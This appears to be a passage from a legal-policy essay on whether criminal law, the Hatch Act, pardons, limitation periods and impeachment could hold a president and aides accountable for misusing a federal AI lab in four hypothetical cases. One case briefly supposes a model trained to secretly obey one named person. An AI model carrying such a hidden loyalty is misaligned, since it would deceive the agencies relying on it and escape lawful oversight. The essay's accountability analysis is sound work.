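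In August Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to move Trump's hush money case to federal court, ruling that covering up an affair is not part of a president's job (Axios' *Trump loses longshot bid to erase hush money conviction* (2026)). A federal appeals court reversed him on 23 November for procedural reasons. It has not decided whether using the evidence broke the immunity rule, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Gets Fresh Chance To Overturn Stormy Daniels Hush Money Conviction* (2026).

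### Would an order to the lab be official?

The president would have his strongest defense in **Case A**, the files on opponents and journalists. He would present them as part of an investigation, and Roberts protected even sham investigations. A prosecutor would answer that the lab is not the Justice Department and charges nobody with crimes. Barrett wrote that she did not read the decision as treating every exercise of the president's duty to enforce the law as a core power. If a court agreed, the prosecutor could point to the existing limits on wiretaps and tax files. But the president could avoid this argument by asking the attorney general to obtain the files, because he would probably have absolute immunity for that conversation.

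In **case B**, the president would rely on his power to speak to the public, since Roberts wrote that most presidential communications are probably official. Roberts also accepted that a president may sometimes speak as a candidate or party leader, and told judges to look at "content, form, and context". Messages that praise a party's candidates and go only to its likely voters look like campaigning. But the context includes who sent them, and messages from a federal lab look more like government business than a rally run by a campaign does, so using public resources could help the president's defence.

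**Case C** favours the prosecutor. In *Clinton v. Jones* (1997), the Supreme Court let a private lawsuit proceed against a sitting president because immunity protects the functions of the office, not the person. Drafting papers for the president's family company serves none of those functions. The president's lawyers would argue that giving instructions to an agency head is official, whatever the subject, so the director could not testify about them. Trump's lawyer has similarly argued in New York that a president's response to claims of personal misconduct can be part of his duties, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump's Lawyers Cite Presidential Immunity*.

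The outcome in **Case D** is uncertain. A president might again invoke his command of the armed forces, and a court could not ask about his motive. But the training data might show that the model obeys one named person rather than whoever holds the office, and no president has authority to order that. The data would also be agency records, so a prosecutor would have a fair argument for showing them to a jury.

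### The Hatch Act

The Hatch Act bars federal employees from using their official authority to influence an election, from raising money for candidates, and from campaigning on duty or in a government building. Some senior White House staff may do political work on duty, but only if the Treasury does not pay for it, so they still could not use the lab's computers for that work.

According to the U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *Hatch Act*, the act covers all civilian executive branch employees except the president and vice president. It generally does not cover contractors' employees, so it would not cover much of the lab's staff if a company ran it.

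Breaking the Hatch Act is not a crime. The usual penalties are dismissal, suspension, a small fine or a ban of up to five years from federal jobs. The Office of Special Counsel investigates, and the Merit Systems Protection Board normally decides the penalty. But by law, complaints against most Senate-confirmed policymakers, probably including the lab's director, go to the president. In May 2024 the office said it would take cases against other White House officials to the Board, according to FedSmith's *OSC Cracking Down on White House Hatch Act Violations* (2024). It reversed this in *OSC Announces Updates to Hatch Act Enforcement Rescinds past Advisory Opinions* (2025), after President Trump dismissed the special counsel. Violations by commissioned White House officers, the senior staff, now go to the president again.

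The president has little reason to punish aides for helping him. In 2019 the Office of Special Counsel recommended that Trump dismiss his counsellor Kellyanne Conway for repeated violations of the Hatch Act, but he kept her. She had said, "let me know when the jail sentence starts", according to CREW's *White House staff will now face real consequences*. In 2021 the office found that at least 13 senior officials in his first administration had broken the act, and nobody disciplined them. Obama also kept his health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, and his housing secretary, Julián Castro, after each broke the act. By contrast, an IRS employee who urged callers to re-elect Obama in 2012 served a 100-day suspension without pay.

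### Crimes that might fit

Some related laws carry prison terms, but only the Justice Department can enforce them, as the U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *OSC Clarifies Its Hatch Act Role in Light of Republican National Convention* (2020) points out.

- **Coercing political activity** (section 610 of the criminal code). Anyone who commands or pressures a federal employee to engage in political activity faces up to three years in prison. The section does not exempt the president. It would fit an order to an engineer in case B, but if the president or an aide typed the request directly into the lab's model, they would not be commanding any employee.
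- **Converting government property** (section 641). This covers anyone who knowingly puts a federal "thing of value" to private use. The maximum is ten years if the value exceeds $1,000, and one year otherwise. The computing in case C costs so little that a prosecutor seeking a felony would have to value the finished legal work instead. Appeals courts have also disagreed about whether government services count as a thing of value.
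- **Keeping secret records** (the Privacy Act). An official who wilfully keeps a system of records on people without publishing a notice of it can be fined up to $5,000. This fits case A, but the penalty is small.
- **Conspiracy to defraud the United States** (section 371). Two or more people who use deceit to obstruct a lawful government function face up to five years. This may be the best charge in case D, since the lab would have deceived every agency that used the model.

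Federal law makes it a crime for a president or an aide to ask the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer. Congress could write a similarly narrow law for an AI lab, but it has not yet done so.

### Aides, pardons and deadlines

Aides have gone to prison for following a president. Haldeman, Ehrlichman and Mitchell each served about a year and a half for the Watergate cover-up. An independent special prosecutor brought that case, and such a prosecutor would have less protection now. The president can direct the Justice Department, and by November 2026 its head was Todd Blanche, who had been Trump's lead defence lawyer at the New York trial (WSB Radio's *Trump granted new chance to potentially erase his hush money case* (2026)). In *Trump v. United States*, Justice Clarence Thomas questioned whether special counsels hold a lawful office. Two weeks later a district judge, Aileen Cannon, dismissed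 the federal classified documents case against Trump because she found that the special counsel had been unlawfully appointed.

Official legal advice could also protect aides. In 2009 the Justice Department declined to prosecute CIA interrogators who had relied in good faith on its legal opinions, even though it had since withdrawn them. If the attorney general wrote that the election messages were public information, an engineer who trusted the memo would have a good defence.

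A president can also pardon anyone for a federal crime before prosecutors bring charges, though not before the crime happens. In 1974 Gerald Ford pardoned Nixon, who had resigned a month earlier. In December 1992 George H. W. Bush pardoned six people in the Iran-Contra affair, including former defence secretary Caspar Weinberger, who was less than two weeks from trial. In November 2025 Trump pardoned more than 70 people linked to the effort to overturn the 2020 election, although none of them faced federal charges for it. Congress cannot prevent such pardons. In 1872 the Supreme Court struck down a law meant to weaken the effect of Civil War pardons.

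The prospect of a pardon may matter most before the crime, when an aide decides whether to help. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an aide sees a 40% chance of discovery, a 50% chance that the next administration wants to prosecute, and a 60% chance of conviction. The chance of punishment is then 12%. If the aide also sees a 70% chance of a pardon, it drops below 4%.

Prosecutors must normally bring federal charges within five years of the crime. If a president serves two terms in a row, the deadline for crimes in the first three years passes before a successor takes office. If the president's party then holds the White House for another term, only crimes from the president's last year can still be charged when that term ends.

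### Could a state prosecute?

A president cannot pardon state crimes, so Trump cannot pardon his own New York conviction. But that case involved a hush-money payment made before he took office and the records of a private company. A state would find it harder to prosecute work done inside a federal lab.

The main obstacle to a state prosecution is a rule from *In re Neagle* (1890). California had charged a federal marshal with murder after he shot a man who was attacking a Supreme Court justice. The Court freed him because a state cannot punish a federal officer who does what federal law authorises and no more than is necessary and proper. A clear federal ban on misusing the lab would help a state prosecute, because an engineer who broke it could hardly claim that federal law had authorised the work.

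The state would still need to charge a crime under its own law, such as unauthorised access to a resident's private data in case A. In case B, federal campaign law might displace state law in races for Congress or the presidency, and Trump's lawyers make a similar argument in New York. Federal officers can also ask to move a state case to federal court, and that dispute has lasted more than three years in Trump's case. No court has settled whether a state may try a sitting president. The New York judge avoided the problem by giving Trump no punishment.

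### Would the threat of prosecution deter a president?

Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in her dissent that a president who ordered the Navy's SEAL Team 6 to kill a political rival would be immune. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson added that the ruling leaves private crimes open to prosecution while protecting the far more dangerous crimes committed with official powers. She doubted that the remote chance of a court later calling an act unofficial would constrain a sitting president.

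Roberts accused the dissenters of "fear mongering on the basis of extreme hypotheticals". He thought the more likely danger was an executive branch that "cannibalizes itself", with each president prosecuting the one before. Critics say almost every president fails to enforce some drug, gun or immigration law, and a prosecutor could call that a conspiracy under section 371. A president who feared prison might then choose a safer policy over a better one.

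Sotomayor replied that every earlier president had believed he could face prosecution and had still acted boldly. The essay *Power and Immunity in Youngstown and Trump v. United States* (2026) also argues that the Constitution's text, history and structure do not support Roberts's opinion.

The indictments of James Comey and Letitia James in 2025 support Roberts's fear that prosecutors will pursue a president's opponents. But immunity covers only presidents, so it protected neither of them. Roberts's argument that presidents need immunity to act boldly is weak in most of the four cases. The country loses nothing if a president hesitates to order party messages, legal work for his family or a secretly loyal model. The argument has some force in case A, since a president may need to act quickly on evidence that a senator is working for a foreign government.

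The House can impeach a president for official acts, even those immune from prosecution, and senators may consider motive. The House needs a simple majority to impeach, but the Senate needs two-thirds to convict, and it has never convicted a president.

| President | Main charge | Best vote for conviction | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Johnson, 1868 | Dismissing the war secretary in defiance of a removal-protection law | 35–19 | 36 |
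| Bill Clinton, 1999 | Lying under oath and obstructing justice | 50–50 | 67 |
| Donald Trump, 2020 | Withholding aid to press Ukraine for investigations | 48–52 | 67 |
| Donald Trump, 2021 | Inciting the attack on the Capitol | 57–43 | 67 |

In 1974 the threat of impeachment and removal was enough to make Nixon resign, once his own party had abandoned him. In 2021 Mitch McConnell, the Senate's Republican leader, voted to acquit Trump because he had already left office, and said the criminal courts could still hold him accountable. Three years later the Supreme Court's immunity ruling greatly limited such prosecutions. Trump's own lawyers had argued that a former president could be prosecuted for official acts if the Senate had first convicted him. Justice Sotomayor noted that the majority's immunity is broader than Trump's lawyers had proposed, because it applies even after a Senate conviction.

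### Writing better criminal laws

**Duties on subordinates.** Congress could make it a crime for anyone at the lab to carry out a forbidden use, and for any aide to request one, whether from a person or directly from a model. The lab's systems could block a sensitive task until a named employee signed for it, so that someone without immunity was always responsible. A junior engineer who reasonably relied on official legal advice should not be punished, but the director and general counsel should not have that defense. The rule is vulnerable in case A, where an aide carrying out a real investigation could argue that Congress was indirectly regulating a core presidential power.

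A ten-year limit on bringing charges would let prosecutors act even if the president's party won the next election. Congress could also pause the limit while a president is in office. The House passed a bill to do that in December 2021, but the Senate never voted on it. Congress would have to make either change before the existing deadline passed, because the Supreme Court held in 2003 that legislatures cannot revive a prosecution after its deadline. But a longer limit would give a vindictive successor more time to bring charges, and the lab would have to keep its logs for as long.

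Congress could define campaign use of the lab as unofficial by saying in the lab's statute that producing messages about a candidate for selected voters is not part of any official's duties, including the president's. Congress cannot decide what the Constitution protects, but the Court's immunity test begins with the president's authority to act, and authority over the lab would come mostly from Congress. Roberts said that breaking a "generally applicable" law does not make an act unofficial, which leaves room for a law written specifically for this purpose. However, in *Nixon v. Fitzgerald*, the Court refused to treat a dismissal as unofficial just because it allegedly broke statutes protecting federal employees. The definition would be more useful if it relied on facts a court could check without asking about motive, such as whether the lab chose recipients by party registration or named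 a candidate in the two months before an election.
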